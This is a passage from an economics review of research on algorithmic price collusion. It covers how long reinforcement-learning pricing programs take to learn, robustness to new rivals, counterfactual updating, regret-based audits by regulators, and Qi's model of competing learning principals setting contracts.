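A threat that works in a simulation harms buyers only if sellers can learn it in a real market. The programs of Calvano and colleagues took about 400,000 periods to settle when they explored little, several million when they explored a lot, and 850,000 on average in the middle of the grid of settings. Each program learned against a single partner that ran the same software. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) lists long, costly training and easy exploitation by competitors among the main barriers to using such programs in practice.

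### From periods to years

How long the learning takes in calendar time depends on how often the sellers reprice:

| Learning time | One price an hour | One price a minute | One price a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 periods (Frick's programs) | 5.7 years | 35 days | 14 hours |
| 400,000 periods (Q-learning, little exploration) | 46 years | 9 months | 5 days |
| 850,000 periods (Q-learning, middle of the grid) | 97 years | 19 months | 10 days |

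Repricing faster speeds up learning only up to a point, because few shops sell enough in one second to learn anything from it. Frick notes that each price has to stay in place long enough for buyers to respond and for the seller to see the resulting profit.

A Q-learner that set one price an hour, with the main settings used by Calvano and colleagues, would still pick two-thirds of its prices at random after eleven years. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) objects that experiments usually let programs explore for as long as they need and ignore economic constraints. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs finish learning, though the early gains are modest.

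Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, at the experiment's discount factor (δ) of 0.95, a seller's earnings after period 165 add less than 0.1 percent to its total discounted profit. The gains from collusion come hundreds of thousands of periods later, so their discounted value is almost zero.

This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but a real firm would be far more patient. A δ of 0.95 per hour would make a dollar earned tomorrow worth 29 cents today. At an ordinary discount rate of 5 percent a year, a dollar earned after 97 years is worth less than a cent, so the delay rules out Q-learning for sellers that reprice hourly. But a dollar earned after 19 months is worth 92 cents, so the delay does not rule it out for sellers that can learn from a new price every minute. Those sellers would need a δ very close to 1, and den Boer and colleagues found that learning to collude became rarer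 at such values.

### Two copies of the same program

In the standard experiment, both sellers start at the same moment with the same algorithm, learning rate, exploration schedule and price list. They also share the same initial table of estimates, which a firm could fill in only if it already knew what every pair of prices would earn. Den Boer and colleagues see signs of a cartel agreement in this synchronisation. They expect the results to hold if firms choose their own learning and exploration rates within reasonable bounds, but are less sure the results would hold if firms started at different times.

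They also ask why a firm would choose Q-learning, and compare it with Exp3, a well-known alternative. Exp3 keeps a running score for each price and charges high-scoring prices more often. It gives more weight to results from prices it seldom charges, to correct for testing them less. It keeps no record of the rival's prices.

Den Boer and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each pairing in the fifteen-price market. Their measure resembles the profit gain Δ but counts discounted profit from the first period onwards, including what the sellers earn while learning. With δ = 0.9999, the seller in each row earned:

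| Seller's own program | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A seller earns more with Exp3 whichever program its rival uses. But two sellers that both use Exp3 earn less than two that both use Q-learning, so the choice of program is itself a prisoner's dilemma. At δ = 0.95 the choice hardly matters, since all four results lie between 0.48 and 0.50.

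These figures cover about the first 84,500 periods, and at the end of them the Q-learner still picks 71 percent of its prices at random. Exp3 is therefore beating a seller that has barely begun to use what it has learned. This is compatible with Calvano and colleagues' finding that there was little scope for exploiting their programs after training, but a firm has to go through the training first. Den Boer and colleagues also suggest a way to exploit a Q-learner that has learned win-stay-lose-shift, the one-period punishment rule. The rival would mix that rule with always charging the low price, in proportions that keep the learner from changing its strategy.

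Carissimo (2025) treats the choice of software as a "meta-game" in which designers tune their algorithms against their rivals'. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* gives further evidence that prices depend on whether sellers run the same software. In its experiments, most of the widely used algorithms reached the competitive price. High prices appeared only when all sellers ran the same symmetric version of certain algorithms, such as UCB, and they disappeared as the number of sellers grew.

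Firms could still end up with the same software without forming a cartel. They might buy it from the same supplier, or their pricing specialists might think the same design works best. Identical software is therefore weak evidence of an agreement, even though it is a demanding condition.

Den Boer and colleagues set five criteria for a colluding algorithm that would matter in practice:

- Demand varies at random.
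- The firms do not know the demand function, and cannot use it to draw up their price lists.
- Researchers measure profit as the firm would, including what it earns during learning.
- The sellers do not have to start at the same time.
- The algorithm performs well against reasonable competitive programs as well as against copies of itself.

They regard the last criterion as crucial. They think a program would probably need three parts to meet it, one to look for a collusive price, one to compete, and one to work out which of the two suits the current rival. Researchers have built programs of this kind, but a firm that installed one would be choosing software designed to collude if it can.

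### A faster learner

Calvano and colleagues suspected that programs would learn faster if they took account of how close prices are to each other, which a Q-table ignores. Frick tests an algorithm called soft actor-critic, which replaces the table with neural networks that can generalise from one price to similar ones. The programs see only market prices and their own profits. Each period works as follows:

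1. The "actor" network takes last period's two prices and produces an average price and a spread. The program draws its new price at random from that range, with prices near the average most likely.
2. The program stores the old prices, its new price, its profit and the prices that followed.
3. It picks 128 stored experiences at random and uses them to update the "critic", which estimates the long-run value of any price in any situation.
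4. It adjusts the actor towards prices that the critic rates highly. A bonus for randomness keeps it exploring.

Over 50,000 periods, the program uses each experience about 128 times on average. It can also explore less where one price is clearly best and more where the best price is unclear. Frick has the programs maximise average profit per period, with no discount factor. With half-hour periods, even a discount factor of 0.99 per period would reduce the weight on profit a year ahead to about 10⁻⁷⁷.

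Frick trained 100 pairs for 50,000 periods. Profits first fell towards the competitive level and then rose. The final Δ ranged from about 0.10 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.30, below the 0.40 Frick gives for random pricing. If both sellers charged the same price, a Δ of 0.30 would mean a price of about 1.56, less than a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The Q-learners often settled on a higher price, 1.78.

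In the forced-deviation test, Frick made each seller in turn switch for one period to the price that would earn it the most against its rival's last price. The switch was unprofitable in 36 percent of tests. Frick's abstract reports this as 36 percent of simulations, but the figure combines the tests of both sellers in each pair, so the share of pairs in which neither seller could gain is at most 36 percent.

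The share of unprofitable deviations was already 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive and a price cut could gain little. It fell to 29 percent at 30,000 periods before rising again. The 36 percent figure alone is therefore weak evidence of learned threats. Frick has better evidence from the pairs that passed the test. In these pairs, the rival lowered its price, and the two sellers then brought prices back up by matching each other's small increases. When Frick repeated the unprofitable deviations for five periods in a row, 83 percent remained unprofitable.

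In the other 64 percent of tests, the deviation was profitable. The gains were typically a few hundredths of a percent or less, but Frick averages the effect of a single deviation over 100 periods. If both sellers charge 1.56, a one-period cut that goes unpunished raises that period's profit by about 1 percent, or 0.01 percent on Frick's measure. We would expect gains this small without any punishment. In about a fifth of the simulations with profitable deviations, the rival punished the cut too mildly to deter it, and further training did not make the punishment harsher.

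Frick maps the complete pricing rules of one representative pair of sellers. After a small price cut, prices return to their high level, but after a larger one they settle near the competitive price. With three sellers, the mean Δ was about 0.25 and 30 percent of sessions reached equilibrium play. With four, a sizeable share of deviations became unprofitable only after about 100,000 periods.

Algorithms that learn faster do not always learn to punish undercutting. Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, another neural-network method, which reached a Δ above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly pricing. But its prices stayed high whatever the rival did, so a rival could undercut it without retaliation. Hettich (2021) used neural networks to speed up Q-learning, but Frick considers the result still too slow to be commercially plausible.

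Frick's results address the objection about speed better than they meet the other criteria set by den Boer and colleagues. In Frick's setup, demand is fixed, both sellers start at the same time with the same algorithm, and the range of allowed prices is calculated from the competitive and monopoly prices. In April 2026, Frick described the learning time as matching what researchers observe in real markets. In the October version, Frick is more cautious and stresses that 50,000 hourly periods would still take years.

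### Programs that meet a stranger

Firms could avoid years of costly experiments by first training their programs in a simulated market. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested whether collusion learned this way carries over to a new rival. They trained pairs of Q-learners using Calvano and colleagues' main settings, but with twenty possible prices, and more than 99 percent of runs converged. They then fixed the learned rules and matched programs from different training runs, either in the same market or in one with different profit parameters.

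Collusion consistently broke down, and the programs played roughly the competitive outcome. Collusion did not return while their rules were fixed, however long they played. When the programs could keep learning, they returned to collusion, but only after so many periods that Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt it would be feasible in a real market.

A small difference in the prices two programs have learned to charge could cause such a breakdown. Suppose one program has settled on 1.78 with its old partner, and the newcomer has settled on 1.70 with another. When they meet, the first program responds to 1.70 as it would to a price cut. The newcomer may punish a price of 1.78 too, since these programs also learn to punish increases. Each program learned how to return to high prices with its old partner, but what it learned may not work with the new one.

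Calvano and colleagues found a similar breakdown when they rematched their own programs with new rivals and turned off random exploration. Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level as the programs adapted. The recovery took less than a tenth of the original 850,000 periods of learning, and they concluded that offline training may be of some use after all. But a tenth of that time is still almost ten years of hourly pricing, or two months at one price a minute.

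Den Boer and colleagues add that a program can learn the board game Go by playing against itself, but a firm cannot learn what its customers will pay without selling to them. Banchio and Mantegazza suggest that offline training may also make collusion less likely, because the coupling they describe depends on correlation between rivals' experiences.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found that high prices could survive a new rival in some market settings if each program saw only its own last price, which forced it to learn simpler patterns. They conclude that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms. But a program with a fixed rule cannot punish a price cut if it cannot see its rival's price. The high prices that survived therefore had no threat of punishment behind them, and a better-informed rival could undercut them.

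### When one seller adopts first

Collusion between learning algorithms may be fragile, but prices can also rise when only one seller uses one. Xu's *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals* starts with two sellers that follow simple rules based on each other's last price. The rules never set a price above the rival's and never respond to a price increase with a cut. One seller then switches to a learning algorithm while the other keeps its rule.

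The learner now faces a fixed rule, so its problem is stable enough for a single Q-learner to solve. Suppose the other seller in the logit market always charges 0.05 less than the learner's last price, but never less than the competitive price. Two sellers with this rule would undercut each other until both charged the competitive price and each earned 0.223. A patient learner can instead raise its price to the monopoly level of 1.925, because its rival will then charge 1.875. The learner then earns about 0.312 and its rival about 0.361.

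Xu proves that neither seller's price falls if the learner is patient enough and settles on a constant price, given these assumptions and some standard ones about demand. Simulations with four common types of rule show the same result. As in the example, the seller that keeps its rule can free-ride and gain more than the one that pays for the new software. If the second seller later adopts a learner too, prices may rise or fall, but they stay above the competitive level.

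This weakens the claim that high prices require identical programs and a simultaneous start. The mechanism resembles the one Brown and MacKay describe, in which a seller raises its price because it knows its rival will follow. It also gives each firm a reason to wait and let the other adopt first.

### Algorithms in markets with people

A new rival may also be a person. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) compared markets in which the sellers were Q-learners, people or a mix of the two. Two or three sellers offered identical products that cost nothing to make, and each chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated buyers each wanted one unit, would pay up to 4 and bought from the cheapest seller. The competitive benchmark was 1 and the monopoly price was 4. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 95 percent, which matched the Q-learners' discount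 factor of 0.95. The Q-learners trained against each other beforehand and kept their pricing rules fixed when they played against people.

With two sellers, markets with only algorithms were always more collusive than those that included people. When one person faced one algorithm, prices were similar to those in markets with only people. The most successful algorithms had learned win-stay-lose-shift, but people responded to them in many different ways, so results in mixed markets varied widely.

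Having one algorithm in a three-seller market made it more competitive than an all-human market. As more sellers used algorithms, prices could rise and even exceed those in all-human markets, especially when the people had little experience of the game.

The payoffs help explain why a third seller makes collusion harder. Two sellers that both charge the monopoly price of 4 earn 120 each. If one cuts its price to 3, it earns 180, a gain of 60, but a single punishment round at the competitive price then costs it 85.5 after discounting. With three sellers, each earns only 80 at the monopoly price, so the same cut gains 100. One round of punishment costs only 57, so it takes two rounds to make the cut unprofitable.

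Normann and Sternberg (2021) found the opposite effect. Prices were significantly higher when one of three sellers was an algorithm than in markets with only people. The researchers had programmed their algorithm to play tit-for-tat, while Werner's had learned its strategy by playing other algorithms. A strategy that people can recognise and respond to may therefore matter more than the presence of an algorithm. But the firms that used the tit-for-tat program earned significantly less than their rivals, so a firm acting alone has little reason to install it.

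## Which features of the algorithm and the market move the outcome

An ordinary Q-learner revises its estimate only for the price it just charged. A seller that knows its rival's price and understands demand could work out what other prices would have earned. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) expect real pricing software to use at least some of this information. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, they compare ordinary Q-learning with counterfactual updating, in which the program also revises its estimates for the prices it did not charge.

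### Learning from prices the seller did not charge

In the basic market, two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to make. Buyers want one unit in total, will pay up to 10 and choose the cheaper seller. The monopoly price is 10, and with 100 prices to choose from, the competitive prices are 2.03 and 2.13. The programs have no memory and give no weight to future profit, so the threat of retaliation can't keep prices high. They also never pick prices at random. Each program's profit estimate for every price starts between 10 and 20, which is more than any price can earn. Each price therefore earns less than its estimate at first, and the program moves on to another.

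Suppose both sellers charge 8. Each earns 3, which is half of the margin of 6. A seller that charged 7.90 instead would serve the whole market and earn 5.90. But this seller values 7.90 at only 2.80, because whenever it tried that price its rival was cheaper and it sold nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimates change as follows:

| | Estimate for 8.00 | Estimate for 7.90 | Next price |
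|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.20 | 2.80 | 8.00 |
| Ordinary updating, after one period | 3.18 | 2.80 | 8.00 |
| Counterfactual updating, after one period | 3.18 | 3.11 | 8.00 |
| Counterfactual updating, after two periods | 3.16 | 3.39 | 7.90 |

Under ordinary updating, the estimate for 8.00 falls towards 3 but stays above 2.80. If the rival is in the same position, both sellers charge 8.00 forever. Under counterfactual updating, the seller finds the profitable price cut after two periods without trying it.

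In 100 simulation runs with ordinary updating, the median price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. With counterfactual updating, all 100 runs settled on 2.13 after about 105 periods. Asker and colleagues also prove that if counterfactual learners that give no weight to future profit settle on constant prices, those prices must be competitive, because the estimate for every price approaches what that price would earn against a constant rival. Ordinary learners can settle on any available price, depending on their starting estimates. Calvano and colleagues found that starting estimates matter in their market too. When they set all of them high and turned off random exploration, their programs learned to collude almost perfectly.

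Random exploration only partly makes up for the missing information. Asker and colleagues let ordinary learners explore for 10,000 periods, about twice as long as the learners had taken to settle without exploration. At the highest exploration setting, the learners were still choosing 40% of their prices at random when exploration stopped. The median price fell to 4.15, still about twice the competitive level, and some runs ended at a price of 10.

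A little economic knowledge can help a program avoid most of this mistake, even without a full model of demand. In another version, the program uses only its own cost and sales, and the rule that a higher price never sells more. If it sells nothing at a price of 6, every higher price would also have sold nothing, so it lowers its estimates for all those prices at once. Final prices in this version ranged from 2.03 to 3.84.

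### Why counterfactual updating does not always restore competition

The result changes when sellers value future profits. Asker and colleagues had the programs choose from 25 prices, with one period of memory and a discount factor of 0.95. The median price was 10 with ordinary updating and 6.25 with counterfactual updating, while the highest competitive price was 2.51.

Counterfactual updating lets a seller calculate what a price cut would have earned today, but the value of a cut also depends on what happens afterwards. Once both sellers have settled on high prices, they never observe what follows a cut, so they can't correct their estimates of its value. A seller whose estimate is low keeps its price high. The estimate may be low because the rival would in fact punish a cut, or it may be left over from early training.

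Threats cannot explain most of the price rise under ordinary updating, because the median price was already 8.75 when the programs had memory but put no weight on future profit. This supports the view that incomplete learning can produce very high prices, at least in a market with identical products and no random exploration. It is also consistent with the evidence of punishment in the logit market, where programs without memory priced almost competitively.

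Firms may have little reason to choose the better-informed program, which uses counterfactual updating. In the market without memory or patience, two ordinary learners ended at an average price of about 8.12, but prices fell to 2.13 if either seller used counterfactual updating. A firm that installs an ordinary learner never does worse than it would with counterfactual updating, and does much better if its rival also installs an ordinary learner. Den Boer and colleagues compared Q-learning with Exp3 and found the opposite, that firms had an incentive to choose the more competitive program.

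The price gap between ordinary and counterfactual learners also shrinks when the programs face new rivals. In a version with patient sellers, Asker and colleagues trained programs in pairs, then matched them with programs they had not trained with and allowed no further learning. The average market price fell from 9.08 to 4.71 for ordinary learners and from 3.91 to 3.10 for counterfactual learners.

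### Auditing a seller for regret

A regulator can also use counterfactual profits. A program that learns well from them should end up with little regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes requiring every pricing program to demonstrate low regret. The regulator would not need to read the program's code or obtain its rivals' records.

Their measure, calibrated regret, also called swap regret, is how much more a seller could have earned by consistently swapping one price for another. One of their examples shows why comparing a seller's earnings with those from the best single price is too lenient. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who place a low value on both products. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as seller 2. No single price would have earned seller 1 more, because none suits both groups as well as two separate prices.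 But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

The audit works as follows:

1. The program records each price it charges, the resulting sales, and the probability it gave to every price on its menu.
2. The auditor uses these records to estimate what other prices would have sold. If the program had a 5 percent chance of charging a price, the sales at that price count twenty times, to make up for the periods when it charged something else.
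3. For each price, the auditor finds the replacement that would have earned the most, and adds up the gains.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation for every production cost that seems plausible and keeps the lowest result.
5. The auditor adds a margin of error and fails the seller if the total exceeds a set limit.

The theorem on low-regret learners implies that high prices cannot last if all sellers have low calibrated regret. A seller that keeps its price high for fear of punishment would fail a strict audit. The audit does not account for the rival's later response, so the short-run profit the seller forgoes by not cutting its price counts as regret, even if a cut would lose money in the long run. In the logit market, this regret is about 0.03 per period at a price of 1.78. Hartline and colleagues intend this result because they regard such arrangements as collusion. But the slower seller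 in Brown and MacKay's model would also fail the audit, although it threatens nobody and only expects its rival to follow its price.

A seller can fail the audit because its program is bad at pricing. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good algorithms are available, and they show how to adapt one to collect the necessary data. The amount of data may be a bigger obstacle. With fifteen possible prices up to 1, a target regret of 0.05 and a program that gives every price at least a 1 percent chance of being chosen, their formula guarantees a reliable verdict, with 95 percent confidence, after about 17 billion periods, or more than 500 years at one price a second. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so less data might be enough in practice, but it offers little assurance to an auditor of an ordinary shop.

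The original audit also requires a seller to charge every price with some probability, including prices it would never want to charge. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement. For a price the seller never considers, the auditor assumes the same sales as at the nearest lower price it does consider. This is the least favourable assumption for the seller, which passes only if its regret is still low.

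### What the audit lets through

Neither version can detect a seller that behaves as if its costs were higher than they are. Hartline and colleagues show that a program can do this even when the seller has given it the true cost. In their simulation, two Q-learners without memory, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome.

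Before any margin of error, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor accepted 0.3 as plausible. The audit's reliability therefore depends on how well the regulator knows sellers' costs. The regulator could investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, or require software suppliers to record the costs their customers enter.

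A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. If it knows that demand is weak on Mondays but charges the same price all week, its prices do not reveal what it knows. Hartline and colleagues reply that human sellers can hide their costs and information in the same ways, and say they aim only to reduce the problem of regulating collusion by algorithms to the existing problem of regulating collusion by people.

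### More sellers

Standard theory says that extra sellers make collusion harder, as the payoffs in Werner's markets illustrated. The experiments by Calvano and colleagues agree with this, since the profit gain Δ fell from 85 percent with two sellers to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. The benchmarks also change with the number of sellers, however. The prices in this table follow from the logit formula, on the assumption that all sellers charge the same price:

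| Sellers | Δ | Competitive price | Price that gives this Δ | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 1.47 | 1.77 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 64% | 1.37 | 1.66 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 56% | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.05 |

In all three cases, buyers pay about 0.30, or roughly a fifth, more than the competitive price. Adding sellers lowers prices, but only by about as much as it would under full competition. Δ falls mainly because the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices widens.

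Δ may also fall partly because learning gets harder. With four sellers, each program's table has more than 750,000 entries, and Calvano and colleagues did not at first increase exploration. When they increased it with three sellers and lowered the learning rate, Δ rose to about 75 percent. Punishments were longer and generally harsher than with two sellers.

People seem to find it harder to collude in larger groups. Calvano and colleagues cite a survey by Potters and Suetens, who found that tacit collusion in early laboratory markets was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. But Calvano and colleagues also cite later experiments in which three or four people coordinated about as well as the algorithms. The laboratory markets differed from the simulated one, and no person plays for hundreds of thousands of periods, so the comparison is weak evidence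 that extra sellers hinder collusion less among algorithms than among people.

Adding sellers does much more to lower prices when high prices come from a learning mistake. In the market without memory or patience, Asker and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of ordinary learners for each number of sellers. Prices ended above the competitive level in all runs with two sellers, 71.5 percent with three, 19.9 percent with four and 0.1 percent with ten. The mistake lasts only if all the sellers happen to settle on the same high price, which becomes less likely as their number grows. With memory and patience, the median price for three ordinary learners was still 9.17.

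### Unequal costs and changing competitors

Economists usually expect cost differences to hinder collusion, because sellers must agree on how to divide the profit as well as how high to set prices. Calvano and colleagues kept one seller's cost at 1 and lowered the other's. Δ fell from 85 percent with equal costs to 76 percent when the second seller's cost was 0.5, and to 71 percent when it was 0.25.

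The fall in Δ is in the direction the theory predicts, but coordination does not seem to become much harder for the programs. To maximise joint profit, the low-cost seller would have to expand and the high-cost seller shrink, perhaps so far that the high-cost seller earned less than under competition. A cartel could pay that seller compensation, but these programs cannot make payments. They settle instead on prices that favour the high-cost seller. At the largest cost difference, if collusion raised the low-cost seller's profit by 10 percent, it would raise the high-cost seller's by about 59 percent. Sharing the gain this way lowers joint profit, which explains at least part of the fall in Δ.

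Entry and exit disrupted collusion more than any other change Calvano and colleagues tried. They let one seller join and leave the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. Δ fell below 60 percent, fewer than one session in ten reached equilibrium, and a sizeable share of price cuts became profitable. Prices were still well above the competitive level. The programs had to learn a larger table as well as cope with uncertainty, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

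### Demand that the sellers cannot foresee

Calvano and colleagues also randomly varied demand by changing how attractive it was to buy nothing. The sellers set prices before they knew the level of demand. In the milder version, if both charged 1.77, between 73 and 90 percent of buyers would purchase from one of them, and Δ was 80 percent. In the stronger version, the range was 65 to 93 percent, and Δ was 70 percent.

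In theory, such shocks harm collusion most when a seller cannot tell a fall in demand from a rival's secret price cut. These programs could see each other's prices, so the shocks only made it harder to learn the profit from each price. The modest fall in Δ is therefore unsurprising. When Calvano and co-authors later removed this ability, the programs still colluded, with occasional price wars after unusually low market prices, as theory predicts.

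### Demand that the sellers can see

Firms often forecast demand before they set prices. This can make collusion harder, because undercutting is most tempting when demand is high. Suppose two sellers of identical products can equally split a monopoly profit of 1 in a slump or 3 in a boom, and slumps and booms are equally likely. Undercutting gains a seller about 0.5 in a slump and 1.5 in a boom. If the sellers then compete forever, the one that undercut loses an average of 1 per period. Deterring undercutting in a boom therefore requires a discount factor of at least 0.6, compared with 0.5 if demand never changed.

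In Rotemberg and Saloner's 1986 model, very patient sellers can charge the monopoly price for each level of demand, so prices are higher in booms. Less patient sellers have to lower their boom prices to reduce the temptation to cheat, sometimes so far that prices are lower in booms than in slumps.

Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, tested Q-learners in a market of this kind. Each program used current demand and past prices to set its price. When the programs gave moderate weight to future profits, they priced much as the theory predicts, fairly high in slumps and close to the competitive level in booms. They earned more overall than they would have with one constant price.

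Patient programs mostly charged the same high price whatever the level of demand, rather than raising prices in booms as predicted. Ye found that price cuts lost money on average at both levels of demand. After a forced cut, prices usually stayed low for a long time and then jumped back, whereas in the logit market they recovered gradually.

Limited memory seems to explain the constant price. The programs remembered past prices but not past demand, so they could not tell whether last period's lower price was a response to a slump or an attempt to cheat. A constant price avoids this confusion. When Ye added past demand to the programs' memory, they still colluded, but the usual pricing pattern changed. The boom-time price cuts also worked only if both sellers could see demand. If only one could, its rival treated low boom prices as cheating, and the resulting price wars lowered prices in slumps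 too.

A regulator who looks for collusion by checking whether prices rise with demand could miss it. Constant prices, or prices that fall in booms, may look harmless, but algorithms can sustain either pattern by punishing rivals that deviate from it.

### Fluctuating costs and two-sided platforms

Random changes in cost can also make an innocent price cut look like cheating. According to Ye, Ballestero showed in 2021 that algorithms could still collude when costs fluctuated at random and sellers took turns setting prices. Taking turns lets a seller respond to a price already in force, so this result may not hold when sellers set prices at the same time.

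A two-sided platform serves two groups that value each other's presence, as a ride-hailing app serves drivers and passengers. In simulations, Q-learning platforms colluded more than sellers in ordinary price competition, and their collusion increased with how much the two groups valued each other's presence. Collusion was generally weaker when users differed more in their tastes or had better alternatives to joining either platform. It increased with the weight the platforms put on future profits, but remained possible when that weight was fairly low.

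Better alternatives should limit prices in any market. The effect of attraction between groups is harder to predict, because a platform that undercuts its rival can win users on one side and then attract more on the other. This makes cheating more rewarding, but the rival can use the same effect to punish it.

### Beyond Q-learning

The experiments on unequal costs, entry, demand shocks and platforms all used Q-learners, so their results may not hold for other algorithms. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared Q-learning with two neural-network methods, deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimisation. Across several markets, the neural-network programs generally settled closer to the competitive price than Q-learners did, and high prices were even less likely when the two neural-network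 methods competed with each other. Trained Q-learners soon earned less than the neural-network programs they faced.

Proximal policy optimisation, however, led to high prices in Frick's experiments with the logit market, one of the markets that Deng and colleagues studied. An algorithm's name is therefore a poor guide to the prices it will set, and details such as how it explores and what it observes may matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

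Researchers have also varied the number of sellers in studies of algorithms other than Q-learning. Adding a third seller lowered Δ much less for Frick's soft actor-critic programs than for Q-learners, though the soft actor-critic programs started with a much lower Δ.

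## What happens when the agents set contracts instead of prices

Firms also compete over the terms they offer the people who work for them. If learning programs set those terms and compete only weakly, workers lose instead of buyers. Economists call the party that pays for a project the principal and the party that carries it out the agent, so the learning programs studied here are principals. *Artificial Intelligence and Dual Contract* (Qi, 2024) simulates two principals, each run by a Q-learner, that compete for the effort of one agent.

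The usual difficulty in such a relationship is that the principal cannot observe how hard the agent works, so it needs a contract that gives the agent a reason to work hard.

### One principal

Qi starts with a single project. The principal invests 1, the agent chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and the project brings in 1 + e. The principal takes back its investment and keeps a share p of the remaining revenue, which Qi calls the "tax rate". The agent keeps (1 − p)e and bears an effort cost of e². Extra effort earns the agent 1 − p per unit and costs 2e per unit, so the agent does best with

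e = (1 − p)/2

The principal therefore gains p(1 − p)/2 beyond its investment. The agent's effort falls from 0.5 at a rate of 0 to 0 at a rate of 1, and the principal gains nothing at either extreme. The best rate for the principal is 0.5, where effort is 0.25 and the gain is 0.125.

Effort is nominally hidden in Qi's model, but the principal can infer it from revenue, since revenue of 1.25 implies an effort of 0.25. Qi builds on a 1990 model by Innes in which effort only raises the chance of a good outcome, so a poor outcome may be due to bad luck. Qi's principal has the simpler task of finding the best of 101 rates by trial and error.

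The program does this well. It settled on a rate of 0.520 with one period of memory, and on 0.515, 0.510 and 0.505 with two, three and four. Qi concludes that longer memory produces more efficient contracts. But the benefit is very small, since the principal loses less than 0.2 percent of the available gain at a rate of 0.52.

### Two principals

In the main experiment, each principal has its own project and sets its own rate, and the agent divides effort between the projects. The agent's cost depends only on total effort, so it puts all its effort into the project where it keeps more per unit. If the rates are 0.30 and 0.31, the agent keeps 0.70 per unit on the first project and 0.69 on the second, so it works only on the first. The principal with the lower rate, p, gains p(1 − p)/2 and its rival gains nothing, much as the cheaper of two sellers with identical products serves the whole market.

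Qi then varies the profit overlap γ, the degree to which each principal's interests include the other's profit. The formula appears in an earlier version of the paper, Fu and Qi (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Dual Contract*. With equal projects, it simplifies to

reward = (1 − γ) × own gain + γ × rival's gain

and γ runs from 0 to 0.5. The table shows what a principal would receive by undercutting its rival when both charge 0.50, if the agent splits effort evenly between equal rates:

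| Profit overlap γ | Each principal when both charge 0.50 | Principal that cuts to 0.49 | Principal that stays at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1250 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0937 | 0.0312 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

At γ = 0, undercutting doubles a principal's reward, and both programs ended at 0.01, the lowest positive rate on the menu. At that rate, the agent keeps almost everything, and the principals together gain about 4 percent of what a single principal would. At γ = 0.5, the lower of the two rates in Fu and Qi's simulations was 0.5, the same as with one principal. Between these settings, the lower rate rose as the overlap increased.

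### Cooperation built into the rewards

At γ = 0.5, each principal receives half of the two projects' combined gain, so each does best by maximising that total, as a single owner of both projects would. Neither has any reason to undercut the other, so neither needs a threat to keep its rate high. Qi describes the high rates at this setting as implicit collusion that emerged without communication, but the programs only had to find the best rate, which one program can do alone.

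Fu and Qi's description of the learning fits this reading. One program finds the rate of 0.5, while the other usually stays above it. The agent does no work for the principal with the higher rate, but that principal receives half of its partner's gain whichever higher rate it charges. It therefore cannot learn from its rewards which of these rates is better, and the two programs seldom settle on the same rate.

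Qi also calls the result "spontaneous coupling", the term Banchio and Mantegazza use for learners whose estimates rise and fall together. But the learners Banchio and Mantegazza studied had conflicting interests, while the principals' interests are identical at γ = 0.5. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (2026) is a closer parallel. It is a theoretical paper that assumes several principals maximise their total payoff. One of its examples is hospitals that jointly hire an ambulance service.

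The results at γ = 0.25 are harder to explain by the rewards alone. A principal that undercuts a rate of 0.50 still raises its reward by half. In a game played once, rates above 0.02 would not be stable, so competition should be almost as strong as at γ = 0, but Qi reports markedly higher profits for the principals at 0.25. Fu and Qi also found that rates rose with overlap, with programs that had no memory and so could not have learned to punish a lower rate.

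A learning mistake seems more likely. With partial overlap, a principal still receives 0.0312, rather than nothing, when its rival undercuts it, so it has less to gain by responding. The smaller difference between winning and losing the agent's effort may also be harder to detect while both programs are choosing many rates at random. Neither version of the paper tests these explanations.

### A principal with an advantage

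Real principals may not be equally attractive to work for. One may be closer to the agent or have a better relationship with them. Qi represents this with a parameter κ, which lowers the agent's cost of effort on project 1 and raises it on project 2. The cost is (1 − κ)e² if the agent works only on project 1 and (1 + κ)e² if the agent works only on project 2.

Fu and Qi set κ at 0.2. With this value, the agent prefers project 1 as long as principal 1's rate is below about 0.18, even if principal 2 charges nothing. At that rate, principal 1 gains about 0.09, whereas if the two principals were equal, the one with the lower rate would gain 0.005 at a rate of 0.01. Qi calls this a "protection effect", and it appears in the simulations at γ = 0, where principal 1's rate stays well above zero. The effect doesn't require collusion, because a competitor with lower costs can charge more without losing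 business.

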